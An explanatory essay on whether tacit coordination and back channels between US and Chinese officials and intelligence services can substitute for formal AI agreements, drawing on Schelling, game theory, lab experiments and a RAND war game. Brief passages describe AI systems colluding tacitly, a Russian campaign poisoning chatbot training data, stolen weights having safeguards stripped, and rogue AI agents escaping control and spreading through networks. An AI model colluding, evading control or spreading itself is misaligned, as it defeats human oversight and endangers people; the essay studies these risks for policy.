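# Tacit Coordination Between Rival Intelligence Services as a Substitute for Formal AI Agreements

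## What quiet coordination between rivals means, and why it is proposed for AI

Tacit coordination between rival states means that each side limits its own conduct because it expects the other to do the same, without an explicit agreement. Writers on diplomacy and arms control often discuss it together with secret contacts, private promises and short written accords, because all of these let governments contain a danger without a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union used all of them during the Cold War to lower the risk of nuclear war. Officials and researchers now propose similar methods for artificial intelligence (AI), mostly between the United States and China.

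The United States and China have no AI treaty. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported this from the American side in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Xinhua (2026) from the Chinese side in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Berkowitz added that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) describe the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The practical question is whether arrangements this loose, or even looser, can serve the purpose of a treaty.

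One reason to consider quiet coordination is that a treaty looks out of reach. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In the same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for notifying Beijing of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, read this as an early sign that public posture and private diplomacy had diverged. Trump again rejected global regulation in November, while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance and treats talks with Washington as an addition, a position its foreign ministry set out in Xinhua's *China is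 willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two governments can still warn each other about a runaway system even though they disagree about what a public agreement should look like, or whether there should be one.

Rivals can have reason to talk about AI without being friends. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, worked to keep the American lead in AI, but argued in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the two AI superpowers must still deal with each other directly about its dangers. Whether they should do so quietly is a separate question, and many people who want a channel also want public rules. Senator Maria Cantwell's plan, described in IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), combines an emergency line to Beijing with mandatory safety standards for AI companies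 at home.

### From tacit restraint to treaty

Arrangements between rivals differ in how much the two sides have put into words and how firmly those words bind them. They can be ranked in four levels.

| Rung | What the two sides have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit coordination | Matching restraint, with nothing agreed in words | Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over Korea; Washington knew, and both governments kept quiet about it |
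| Informal understanding | Spoken or written words that neither side treats as legally binding | In October 1962 Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey |
| Executive agreement | A written international agreement that a US president makes without the Senate vote a treaty needs | The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), with rules for warships and aircraft meeting at sea |
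| Ratified treaty | A written agreement that takes effect for the United States only after two-thirds of the senators voting have approved it | The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which barred nuclear tests everywhere except underground |

The upper two rungs follow American constitutional practice. International lawyers use "treaty" more broadly, for almost any written agreement that binds states under international law, as many executive agreements do. The US-China incident channel appears to be an informal understanding, judging by what the two governments have published. Its public basis is a White House fact sheet and a matching Chinese statement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The wording is nearly the same, but the American text has "SI" where the Chinese one has "AI".

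Communication separates the bottom rung from the next. Economists draw this line between firms that fix prices by talking and firms that keep prices high merely by watching each other, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) applies it to AI systems that might collude. The paper also points out that if two parties' decisions are correlated, either information has passed between them or a common cause has acted on both, which is true of states as well. Tacit coordination therefore requires observation even though it doesn't require promises, because a government that holds back in the hope that its rival will do the same has to be able to see whether the rival does.

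This is a serious difficulty with AI, because a company or an army can train a model inside an ordinary-looking data centre, whereas a missile test is hard to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a world in which countries hold back from the most dangerous AI projects because each expects its rivals to sabotage them. Such a standoff might arise without explicit coordination. But the paper also suggests that early agreements against secrecy may be critical to it, since without them no country could trust that the others had no undetectable project under way. If so, the tacit arrangement would depend on an explicit one and could not replace formal agreements entirely.

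Secrecy is separate from formality. Robert Kennedy's assurance about Turkey was explicit, but both governments hid it for years. A tacit limit may be visible to any newspaper reader, and governments can classify a written, binding agreement. A back channel, a confidential line of contact that bypasses ordinary diplomacy, can serve arrangements at any level of formality, and the people who run it need not be officials. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs an unofficial US-China channel on AI that both governments have relied on for months, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

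### Who did the talking

Arguments for quiet coordination on AI rely heavily on two Cold War precedents that people can easily misremember as unwritten deals or the work of spies.

The Washington-Moscow hotline is the model for Senator Cantwell's proposal and the source of the "red telephone" comparison that some have applied to the US-China incident channel. It linked the two heads of government and rested on a written memorandum that American and Soviet diplomats signed in Geneva in June 1963. INCSEA was also a written agreement, which the US Secretary of the Navy and the Soviet navy's commander signed at the 1972 Moscow summit. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it provided for incident reports through naval attachés and a yearly review meeting. Attachés, who are officers posted to embassies, gather information on foreign forces as part of their job, but the navies ran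 the arrangement. Neither accord went to the Senate as a treaty. Both are good evidence about short written agreements between enemies, but they provide very little evidence about what rivals can achieve without a written agreement or through their intelligence services.

An intelligence service is a government body that collects information other states want to keep secret, analyses it for the country's leaders, and protects its own government's secrets from foreign services. Some services also carry out covert action, which means influencing events abroad while hiding their government's role. The United States divides the work among many agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), which recruits human sources, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) both spies abroad and catches spies at home.

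Rival intelligence services sometimes talk to each other because their chiefs often have direct access to the national leader and their officers are used to meeting without publicity. A government can deny a meeting between spies more easily than one between foreign ministers, and can hold it while official relations are frozen. Intelligence officers may also be the only people on either side who have seen the evidence. In the 1980s the CIA and the Soviet KGB kept open a line that they called the Gavrilov channel. In November 2022 the CIA's director, William Burns, met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara to warn against using nuclear weapons. The Ankara meeting is an example of intelligence diplomacy, in which spy chiefs or intelligence officers carry messages or negotiate for their governments. Such contacts are only part of the record that people cite when they recommend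 quiet channels.

Intelligence services have a stake in AI diplomacy whether or not they conduct it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the NSA and the MSS among many agencies with some claim on the subject, and finds that no single American institution is clearly responsible for risk-reduction diplomacy with China. This could favour the services, which already have secure communications and a habit of discretion. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, instead propose a voluntary channel, formally recognised by both governments and hosted by civilian agencies. It would carry technical facts about an incident but could not be used to exchange intelligence or argue over blame.

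### What there is to coordinate about

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, compromise or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A hijacked AI system attacking power grids in several countries would qualify. A model whose answers slowly get worse would not, because it needs repair rather than an urgent response.

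Real events fit such definitions less neatly. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests criteria for involving other countries on ten incidents. The criteria exclude the reported Israeli use of AI to identify targets, because military targeting is outside their scope. They cover a Russian operation in which a network of more than 280 websites with links to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation where AI developers would collect it as training data. An audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims 33 percent of the time. This case would probably stay off the channel under Karson and Koh's rules, which direct clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere. But it shows why intelligence services keep coming up in the discussion, since the operation was uncovered by intelligence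 analysts, journalists and media auditors rather than by monitoring of the AI systems.

The other large worry is model theft, which means taking a model's weights without permission. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, a process that takes enormous computing power for a leading model. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable computers can run the model and try to remove its developer's safeguards. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft for some time, and no one can reliably recall a copy that has spread.

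Distillation is different from stealing a model's weights, although political arguments often treat them as the same. A developer sends many questions to someone else's model and trains a new model on the answers. The weights never leave the owner's computers. The new model picks up some of the original's abilities but may fall well short of it on others. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, so the dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of use. From the outside, this can look like heavy use by an ordinary customer. A government warning its rival about stolen weights could point to a break-in, but a government complaining about distillation would first have to show that anyone had done anything wrong.

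The two governments share an interest in preventing the theft of powerful AI models only when the thief is an outsider. After Trump's visit to Beijing earlier in 2026, Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors, and Karson and Koh likewise count theft by outsiders among the risks that both governments share. But in the first hours after a theft, when a warning would be most useful, the victim may not know whether the thief is an outsider or the other government.

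Even exchanges that look friendly carry risks. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) grades possible joint projects by whether they would speed up AI everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets or create an opportunity for harm. It finds that drafting common protocols carries almost no risk of helping the rival, because it involves sharing no expertise that could advance the rival's systems. Shared work on testing is somewhat riskier, since the methods for measuring a model's best performance are similar to the methods for eliciting it. Yet the American and Chinese governments planned to share testing methods, among other things, in their November dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

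### What "substitute" could mean

People who call quiet coordination a substitute for an AI agreement may mean quite different things. The boldest reading is permanent replacement, in which the two governments never sign anything, and mutual restraint and a few private contacts are enough to limit the danger. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which fits this reading, though he was speaking of regulation in general.

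A more modest idea is to use quiet contacts until an agreement exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts about as strict an accord as anyone has proposed, but even it calls for secure channels between senior American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs early on, with binding rules later. Roytburg reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, described a similar sequence to the UN Security Council in September 2026, beginning with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on making biological weapons with AI, followed by ways of checking each other's promises and then a global alert system. Quiet contact can also support an agreement already in force by letting the parties sort out a suspected breach before they accuse each other in public.

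These readings set different standards. A replacement would have to do what treaties do, including defining what counts as a violation and surviving a change of leaders. A stopgap needs to last a few years without making the later agreement harder to reach, which it might do if leaders came to think the problem was already under control. For support, it may be enough that each service responds when the other contacts it. Evidence that a back channel once calmed a crisis makes the case for support much stronger, though it barely helps the case for replacement.

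### Evidence about things meant to stay secret

The evidence on quiet coordination between rivals comes from theory, experiments and war games, case histories, the short record of US-China contacts on AI, and law. Each has a weakness that the others only partly offset. Theory can predict when restraint should hold between two calculating players, but it cannot show that real governments behave like them. Experiments let researchers control the conditions, but the participants are usually volunteers with little to lose. Law determines what officials may do in secret and whom they must tell, but not whether quiet coordination works.

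Case histories seem to be the best guide to whether secret contacts work, but they are not a fair sample. Historians know only about the contacts that leaked, that a government declassified, or that a retired official chose to write about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty secret contacts took place and ten of them worked. If two successes and six failures become public, the apparent success rate is 25 percent. If six successes and two failures become public instead, it is 75 percent. Nobody knows which way the real bias runs. Governments have good reason to keep quiet about a contact that still works, and a failure may cause a crisis and then an inquiry. On the other hand, officials favour triumphs in their memoirs, and agencies have little wish to publish their embarrassments. The archives are also uneven, since far more has come out about American dealings with Moscow than about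 anything the MSS has done.

Tacit coordination is even harder to document, because there may be no meeting to leak and no paper to declassify. The historian sees two states holding back and infers that each did so because of the other. That may be true, but they may also have held back separately, out of fear, expense or lack of means. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* allows for this kind of common cause when two parties act alike. Distinguishing these explanations requires records of what leaders on both sides believed at the time, and for most rivalries at most one side's records are open.

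## Theory: when rivals can coordinate without an agreement

Most research on when rivals can make their restraint conditional on each other's comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

*Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control* (Downs and Rocke, 1987) defines tacit bargaining as one state's attempt to influence another's policy through its own behaviour rather than through diplomatic exchanges. For example, a government at war might stop bombing civilian targets in the hope that its enemy will do the same. If the enemy does, the two have coordinated tacitly. Few states rely on behaviour alone, and Downs and Rocke think the theory still applies when rivals also talk, though it explains less the more they talk.

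### Settling on the same limit

Both sides have to arrive at the same limit without discussing it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a similar problem. He asked a group in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if neither could contact the other. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People could choose Grand Central without liking it, as long as they thought the other person would expect them to go there. An option that stands out to both parties in this way is called a focal point.

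Schelling then gave the players conflicting interests. Two commanders each had to draw on a map the line their troops would occupy. Each wanted as much land as possible, but the troops would fight unless the lines matched. Of 43 respondents, 28 drew their line exactly along the river, and the other 15 drew 14 different lines. The river did not divide the land fairly, but the map had only one river and several roads. Schelling called his sample unscientific, and later researchers tested the idea in proper experiments.

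Schelling concluded that a limit reached without full discussion has to differ from the alternatives in kind and not just in degree. His example is poison gas, which Germany and Britain refrained from using against each other in the Second World War. They might have converged on using gas only for defence, or only against soldiers, and that might have been more even-handed. But any such rule would have raised questions about where, when and how much, which "no gas" avoided. Extra detail can even hide a focal point. When Schelling asked people with incomes of $100 and $150 to split a $25 tax without conferring, most settled on $10 and $15. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, most split it evenly.

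A rule that no AI system may order a nuclear launch has the all-or-nothing form that Schelling had in mind, unlike a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Both sides might still settle on a cap that is a round number or copied from an existing law, since Schelling found that simplicity and precedent help bargainers converge. But any developer close to the cap would have reason to dispute how computing power is counted.

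A proposal can become a focal point even if nobody answers it. Schelling imagines two people on a plane, one of whom remarks that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill. If they later parachute out separately, both will go to the hill, even if the second thought the idea was stupid. By the same reasoning, a government can propose a limit even to a rival that refuses to discuss one. But the rival may have a motive for refusing. A passenger might be careless with the plane if he were sure the two would find each other on the ground, and Schelling thought Moscow might avoid preparing to limit a war for fear of making Washington bolder. A government could likewise be suspicious of an AI incident channel if it thought the channel would make its rival less careful.

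### Arms control by example

Schelling and Morton Halperin applied this reasoning to peacetime weapons programmes in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They started from the premise, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), that enemies are never purely in conflict, since both want to avoid an unwanted war, reduce the costs and risks of the competition, and limit the violence if war comes. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019), they counted unilateral steps, tacit arrangements and negotiated agreements as arms control, and did not assume that fewer weapons were always better.

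*Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which Schelling wrote in 1960, gives the clearest account of the mechanism (Schelling, 2005). A government proposes a limit by observing it, and continues only as long as the other side does something comparable. At the time, the United States and the Soviet Union were both refraining from nuclear tests without a signed agreement. Each would probably have resumed if the other had, and Schelling regarded the expectation of such a response as the main sanction behind any arms-control agreement, signed or not. The restraint lasted just under three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

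Tacit coordination does not require goodwill. Schelling suspected that rivals would struggle to reach a real understanding unless they could admit their distrust. He pointed out that ancient despots who hated each other exchanged hostages, and even exchanged spies so that authentic information could pass between them.

A 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin, which Downs and Rocke cite, shows what a bid for matching restraint might look like. While building a new force of small missiles, the United States would send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, pile 20 metres of earth over half its Minuteman missile silos and put half its strategic bombers in storage. It would then invite Moscow to follow within six weeks, and make the arrangement permanent if Moscow did. The Soviets could hardly have missed these steps, and Washington could have reversed them if Moscow did not respond.

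Opinions differ on how far such steps can replace treaties. Researchers at Stanford's Center for International Security and Arms Control (1998) examined reciprocal unilateral measures as a substitute for treaties during a period when governments could cut weapons faster than diplomats could negotiate. Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, considered tacit bargaining especially relevant to maintaining existing treaties.

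The main weakness of bargaining by conduct is that the other side can misread it. A treaty can work even if the parties never understand each other's motives, as long as its words are clear. Schelling argued that with an unwritten limit, the rival has to understand the purpose of what it sees to know what would count as a fair response. If the United States built more missile submarines because they could survive an attack and so did not have to fire in a hurry, Moscow might see only more missiles.

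*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) considers four sources of uncertainty in an arms race: deliberate deception, poor intelligence, mistakes of interpretation and weak control over one's own side. Downs and Rocke later simulated a race in which a state did not know whether its opponent would match every move, keep building regardless, or answer a friendly gesture with a smaller one. They included some bias in perception, remarking that a larger bias would make tacit bargaining almost impossible and that assuming less would be historically naive.

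A small bias in estimating a rival's build-up can do a lot of damage because it compounds. Suppose two governments only want to keep pace, but each overestimates the other's latest build-up by 10 percent. If one builds 100 missiles, the other counts 110 and builds that many, and the first then counts 121 and builds that many. By the eighth response the build-up has more than doubled, though each government believes it has only been matching the other.

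### How much the future has to matter

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of a temptation to cheat. Two governments each decide whether to observe a limit. The table gives one government's payoffs, and the other's are the mirror image.

| | Rival observes the limit | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Break it | 5 | 1 |

A government does better by breaking the limit whatever its rival does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Two calculating governments that met only once would therefore both break it and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Repetition can change this, because a government that cheats may lose its rival's restraint in later rounds.

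Suppose that each government holds back until it detects a breach, and after that never holds back again. Let q be the chance of detecting a breach in the round when it happens. Let d be the weight that a government puts on the next round compared with the present one, so that with a d of 0.9 a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now. Steady restraint brings 3 in every round, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A government that cheats once gets 5 now. With probability q it then gets 1 in every later round, and otherwise restraint continues as before. Restraint holds if

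3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d[q × 1/(1 − d) + (1 − q) × 3/(1 − d)]

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and collecting terms gives

d ≥ 1/(1 + q)

If every breach is discovered, a weight of 0.5 is enough. The weight has to be at least 0.8 if one in four is discovered, and at least about 0.91 if one in ten is.

The weight d reflects the chance that the relationship will end and the length of a round, as well as patience. A leader who sees a one-in-ten chance in each round that the relationship will end cannot sensibly set d above 0.9. At 0.9, restraint fails if only a tenth of breaches are detected. Downs and colleagues treat the length of a round as the time a government needs to notice a move and respond, so two states that can respond within a week play one round a week. Faster responses raise d because the next round comes sooner.

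*Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) shows that cooperation is also more likely when a state gains little by exploiting its rival and loses little by being exploited. If the reward for cheating rises from 5 to 9, d must be at least 0.75 when every breach is detected, and at least about 0.92 when one in four is. Leaders who expect the winner of an AI race to gain a lasting advantage see a larger reward for cheating. If the advantage were decisive, there would be no later rounds in which to punish the cheat, so the other side would need another deterrent, such as threatening to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

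If either government would rather race than see both hold back, the two have nothing to coordinate about, and neither patience nor better detection will help. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this situation Deadlock and advises checking for it before asking why two states failed to realise a common interest.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objects that the repeated game covers only keeping a bargain and leaves out the argument over its terms. A government that cares a lot about the future has more reason to comply, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will have to live with them for a long time. A focal point can shorten that argument, to the disadvantage of whichever side gets the worse terms.

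### False alarms and the value of an explanation

Governments also mistakenly detect breaches that never happened. If each round has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and nobody forgives it, restraint lasts 20 rounds on average. At 1 percent, it lasts 100. False alarms also weaken the incentive to comply, because a government that may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. If f is the chance of a false alarm, and q is now the chance that a breach leads to punishment, the condition becomes d ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f).

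| Chance that a breach leads to punishment | Weight needed with no false alarms | With false alarms in 1% of rounds | With false alarms in 5% of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.00 |

The bottom right-hand figure means that restraint is impossible for any government that discounts the future at all.

This gives a rough idea of how much a channel for explanations would help. If it cleared up four out of five false alarms, the rate would fall from 5 percent to 1 percent and restraint would last five times as long. Schelling wanted rivals to know in advance who would contact whom, what evidence could show that an alarm was false, and where to find inspectors within a few hours' travel. Once a crisis had begun, there might be no time to choose and train anyone.

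A cheat can also use the same channel to explain away a real breach. Suppose that a quarter of breaches would lead to punishment, but the channel lets cheats avoid it in half of those cases. The chance of punishment then falls to 12.5 percent. The weight each side must place on the future for cooperation to hold rises from 0.87 to about 0.90, even though the channel has cut false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent. Explanations therefore need evidence that the other side can check. After an AI incident, that might mean computer logs that neither a company nor its government wants a rival to read.

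Real governments can be more forgiving than the ones in this model. If they punish a suspected breach for a few rounds and then return to restraint, a false alarm does less harm, but a government that cheats also loses less.

### Why secrecy can help

A leader who believes that an alarm was false or a breach minor may still feel unable to let it pass once the public knows. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018) examines this problem in limited wars. According to a review for H-Diplo/ISSF, Carson argues that states intervene covertly partly to hide their role from hawkish citizens who might demand escalation. Enemies often find out but keep the secret, as Washington did with the Soviet pilots over Korea, because exposing the intervention would put pressure on their own leaders to respond.

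The same discretion could help a government accept a rival's explanation of an AI incident. It would help less if companies, customers or outside researchers had noticed the incident before either government did.

In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that covert action can credibly signal a state's intentions, citing Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan. Most scholars, they say, have thought that it reveals little about intentions because it lacks the publicity that makes a signal credible. O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, sets out their three reasons for disagreeing. A covert operation uses up resources that the state cannot recover, risks provoking the other side to escalate, and exposes a leader to trouble at home, so a leader who accepts all this appears to be serious.

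O'Rourke finds the argument persuasive, but notes that open intervention usually involves more of each cost, so choosing the covert version could equally suggest a lack of commitment. She counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and six overt ones. She argues that in most of the American interventions, the stakes were too low for Washington to invade. She also asks how the other side can know that a secret operation is a message at all.

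The theory also concerns a different kind of message from the one AI restraint requires. Carson and Yarhi-Milo explain how a state can show in secret that it is determined to stand firm. A government offering restraint has to show that it will not do something, and spending money on a covert operation is no evidence of that. The government would have to give something up where its rival can see it, as Garwin proposed.

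### What it costs to break a private promise

Leaders who break a public promise may lose support among voters, legislators and allies, a loss that political scientists call an audience cost. If the promise was private, they can deny that they ever made it. Sceptics conclude that a rival learns very little from private assurances, since a government that planned to cheat would give the same ones.

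One answer is that the rival can punish cheating itself. With the original payoffs and a d of 0.9, cheating brings an extra 2 now. If the rival notices, the cheater loses 2 in every later round, which is worth 18 today, even if voters never learn of the breach. But if the rival detects only one breach in ten, the expected loss is 1.8 and cheating is worthwhile. The rival can also threaten to publish a secret promise, but only if it can prove the promise was made and can tolerate the publicity itself.

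Talk alone can still matter when both sides are arming out of fear. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two players who would almost certainly prefer that neither bought new weapons, but each suspects that the other might be one of the rare players who would buy them regardless. Under some conditions this small doubt makes an arms race certain. But if the doubt is small enough, the players can bring the chance of a race close to zero by exchanging messages first. Talk does not have this effect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by being believed and then cheating.

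The sceptics' objection is therefore stronger for some claims than for others. A private warning about an AI system that has escaped control is somewhat credible, because neither government wants such a system at large, but a private assurance that nobody is secretly training a more powerful model is much less so.

### Five conditions to test

All these models treat a government as a single player, which real governments are not. A naval captain or a company may break a limit that the national leader wanted to keep, and the rival often cannot tell this from a deliberate breach. Secrecy makes the problem worse, since people cannot respect a limit they don't know about. Oye adds that cooperation gets harder as the number of players grows. In AI, those players include private developers and other countries as well as the two governments.

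Experiments and case histories can test the theory against five conditions:

1. Breaches can be seen. Each side has a good enough chance of noticing a breach while it can still respond.
2. The limit is obvious. Officials on both sides, asked separately, would describe the same line.
3. The game repeats. Both sides expect to go on dealing with each other, and neither thinks that one successful breach would settle the rivalry.
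4. Each side controls its own actors. Leaders can make their armed forces, intelligence services and companies keep to the limit.
5. Messages are believed. The sender can offer evidence, has given up something of value, or would gain nothing by lying.

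## Experiments and war games: how well people coordinate without agreeing

Schelling's New Haven respondents did not care where in New York they met, as long as they met. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied this kind of problem in the laboratory using pure coordination games, in which two players win the same prize if they make the same choice, whatever it is. Experimenters have repeatedly found that players in these games match much more often than they would by choosing at random. Rival governments seldom face a problem this easy, because most limits suit one of them better than the other.

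### When one side gains more

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points is Limited*, tested how well players coordinate when they prefer slightly different outcomes. They paired students in a class randomly and anonymously, asked each to choose X or Y, and told both that it was in their interest to match. In the first version, a matching pair won $5 each and a mismatched pair won nothing. 76 percent of players chose X, so two players drawn at random would have matched 64 percent of the time.

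In the second version, matching on X paid $5 to Player 1 and $6 to Player 2, while matching on Y paid the reverse. Choosing the letter that paid more could gain a player $1 but risked losing $5. Even so, 67 percent of the students playing as Player 1 chose Y, and 61 percent of those playing as Player 2 chose X. The chance of a match fell to 46 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected if they had chosen at random.

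Governments have far more than a few dollars at stake, so they might try harder to coordinate. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, tested this idea on 288 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student played once, sealing a slip marked A or B in an envelope. Prizes ranged from about 50 pence to £15, and in the unequal games, matching choices paid one player 20 percent more than the other.

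| Prize for matching | Chance of a match with equal prizes | Chance of a match with unequal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 pence | 75% | 50% |
| About £5 | 72% | 50% |
| About £15 | 96% | 50% |

Raising the prize to £15 made coordination nearly perfect when the players' interests were identical, but had no effect when their interests differed. Parravano and Poulsen suggest that unequal prizes may lead people to think as individuals instead of as a team, or to doubt that the other player will pay attention to the label. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found that players are more likely to look for the option that is best for the pair when it also shares the gains more equally than the alternatives.

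The American and Chinese governments are in something like the unequal game when they consider limits on how powerful AI systems may become. A freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead, while a cap at a level neither country has reached would give China time to catch up. Both governments might prefer either limit to none, and still end up with none because each was waiting for the other to accept the worse terms. A ban on letting AI order a nuclear launch is closer to the equal game, since both sides would give up about the same amount. Tacit coordination looks more promising for limits of that kind than for limits on AI capabilities, where the side that gives up more will probably want compensation and the two will have to discuss it.

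The students' failure may overstate the problem, because the letter A is a weak focal point compared with the river on Schelling's map. His two commanders also had conflicting interests and could have drawn any line, yet two respondents picked at random would have drawn the same line about four times in ten. A sufficiently conspicuous limit might work even when the two sides gain unequally from it. The students also had only one attempt, whereas governments can watch each other, adjust and try again.

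### Forgiving what may be an accident

A government that deals repeatedly with a rival has to decide what to do when the rival appears to break a limit, perhaps by accident. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, put 384 people at a Harvard laboratory in this position. In each round, a player could accept a loss to give a partner a larger benefit, or could refuse. After every round, the pair had a seven-in-eight chance of playing another. In the main version of the game, the computer reversed one move in eight. Players knew the error rate but could not tell whether their partner had intended the move they saw. They were anonymous to each other and could not communicate.

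Cooperation depended heavily on how much players could gain from it. When the benefit was one and a half times the cost, two calculating players could have sustained cooperation if they made no errors, but not with errors in one move out of eight. Players in this version cooperated in 32 percent of rounds. When the benefit was two to four times the cost, cooperation was sustainable despite the errors, and the rate rose to between 49 and 61 percent. Reviewing earlier experiments without errors, Fudenberg and colleagues similarly note that people rarely cooperate much where the theory rules it out, but may also fail to cooperate where the theory allows it.

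They then varied the error rate while keeping the benefit at four times the cost.

| Moves that the computer reversed | Rounds with cooperation | Players who kept cooperating after a partner's first breach | Players who returned to cooperating after retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

The difference between 78 and 82 percent could easily be chance, so a modest error rate did no measurable damage to cooperation. Players who knew that accidents happened were much slower to retaliate. Restraint held up better in this experiment than in the model where a single false alarm ends it for good, although it still declined when errors became frequent.

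Players could not explain a breach to their partners, but many said in a questionnaire afterwards that they had kept cooperating after a first breach because they took it for an error. A simple calculation shows when this is reasonable. Suppose that three-quarters of players always mean to cooperate, the rest never do, and one move in eight is the opposite of what the player intended. If a partner defects in the first round, the chance that it was an accident is only 30 percent. If the partner cooperated once before defecting, the chance is 75 percent, and after two cooperative rounds it is about 95 percent. By this reasoning, a government has more reason to forgive a breach by a rival that has observed a limit for years than by one that has only just begun.

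A cheat can deliberately build up a good record. Some of the Harvard players reported cooperating at first and then defecting, hoping their partners would blame the computer. This trick may have been rare, since the researchers detected no measurable share of players who cooperated once and defected from then on. Simpler bad faith was common, with an estimated 14 to 23 percent of players always meaning to defect in the versions where cooperation was sustainable.

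In those versions, cooperative strategies still earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies let a first breach pass, and many of them tried to restore cooperation after a punishment. But if a player punishes only after two breaches in a row, an opponent can exploit this by cheating every other round. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016, and FORRT's replication database records the result as a success in its entry on *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

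In this experiment, both players saw the same move, and the only doubt was whether the partner had intended it. That is a fair model of an AI system that malfunctions and damages another country's network, but a poor model of an intelligence report that a rival is secretly training a forbidden system, since the two governments may not even agree that anything happened. Aoyagi and Fréchette came closer to that situation in a 2009 experiment that Fudenberg and colleagues summarise. Their players never saw a partner's move and had only an unreliable signal of it. When there was noise, they reacted to the latest signal and ignored earlier ones. Forgiveness based on a long record may therefore be harder to sustain when the record is in doubt.

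Intelligence services make that doubt worse, because part of their work is to hide what their own side is doing. Players in the Harvard laboratory could not conceal or fake a move. They also could not recruit a source to find out what a partner had intended, and recruiting sources is the main way a service might do better than the students did.

### War games about AI crises

War games and tabletop exercises use participants who are closer to the real decision-makers, but are much less tightly controlled. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game that the American research organisation RAND began holding in spring 2025. The four groups, made up of 17 current or former US officials and 33 analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers for two hours.

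In the first half, a cyberattack had seized control of vehicles, drones, robots, and parts of the water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer networks around the world.

Every group's response depended on who was responsible. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war that called for moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with Beijing immediately to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

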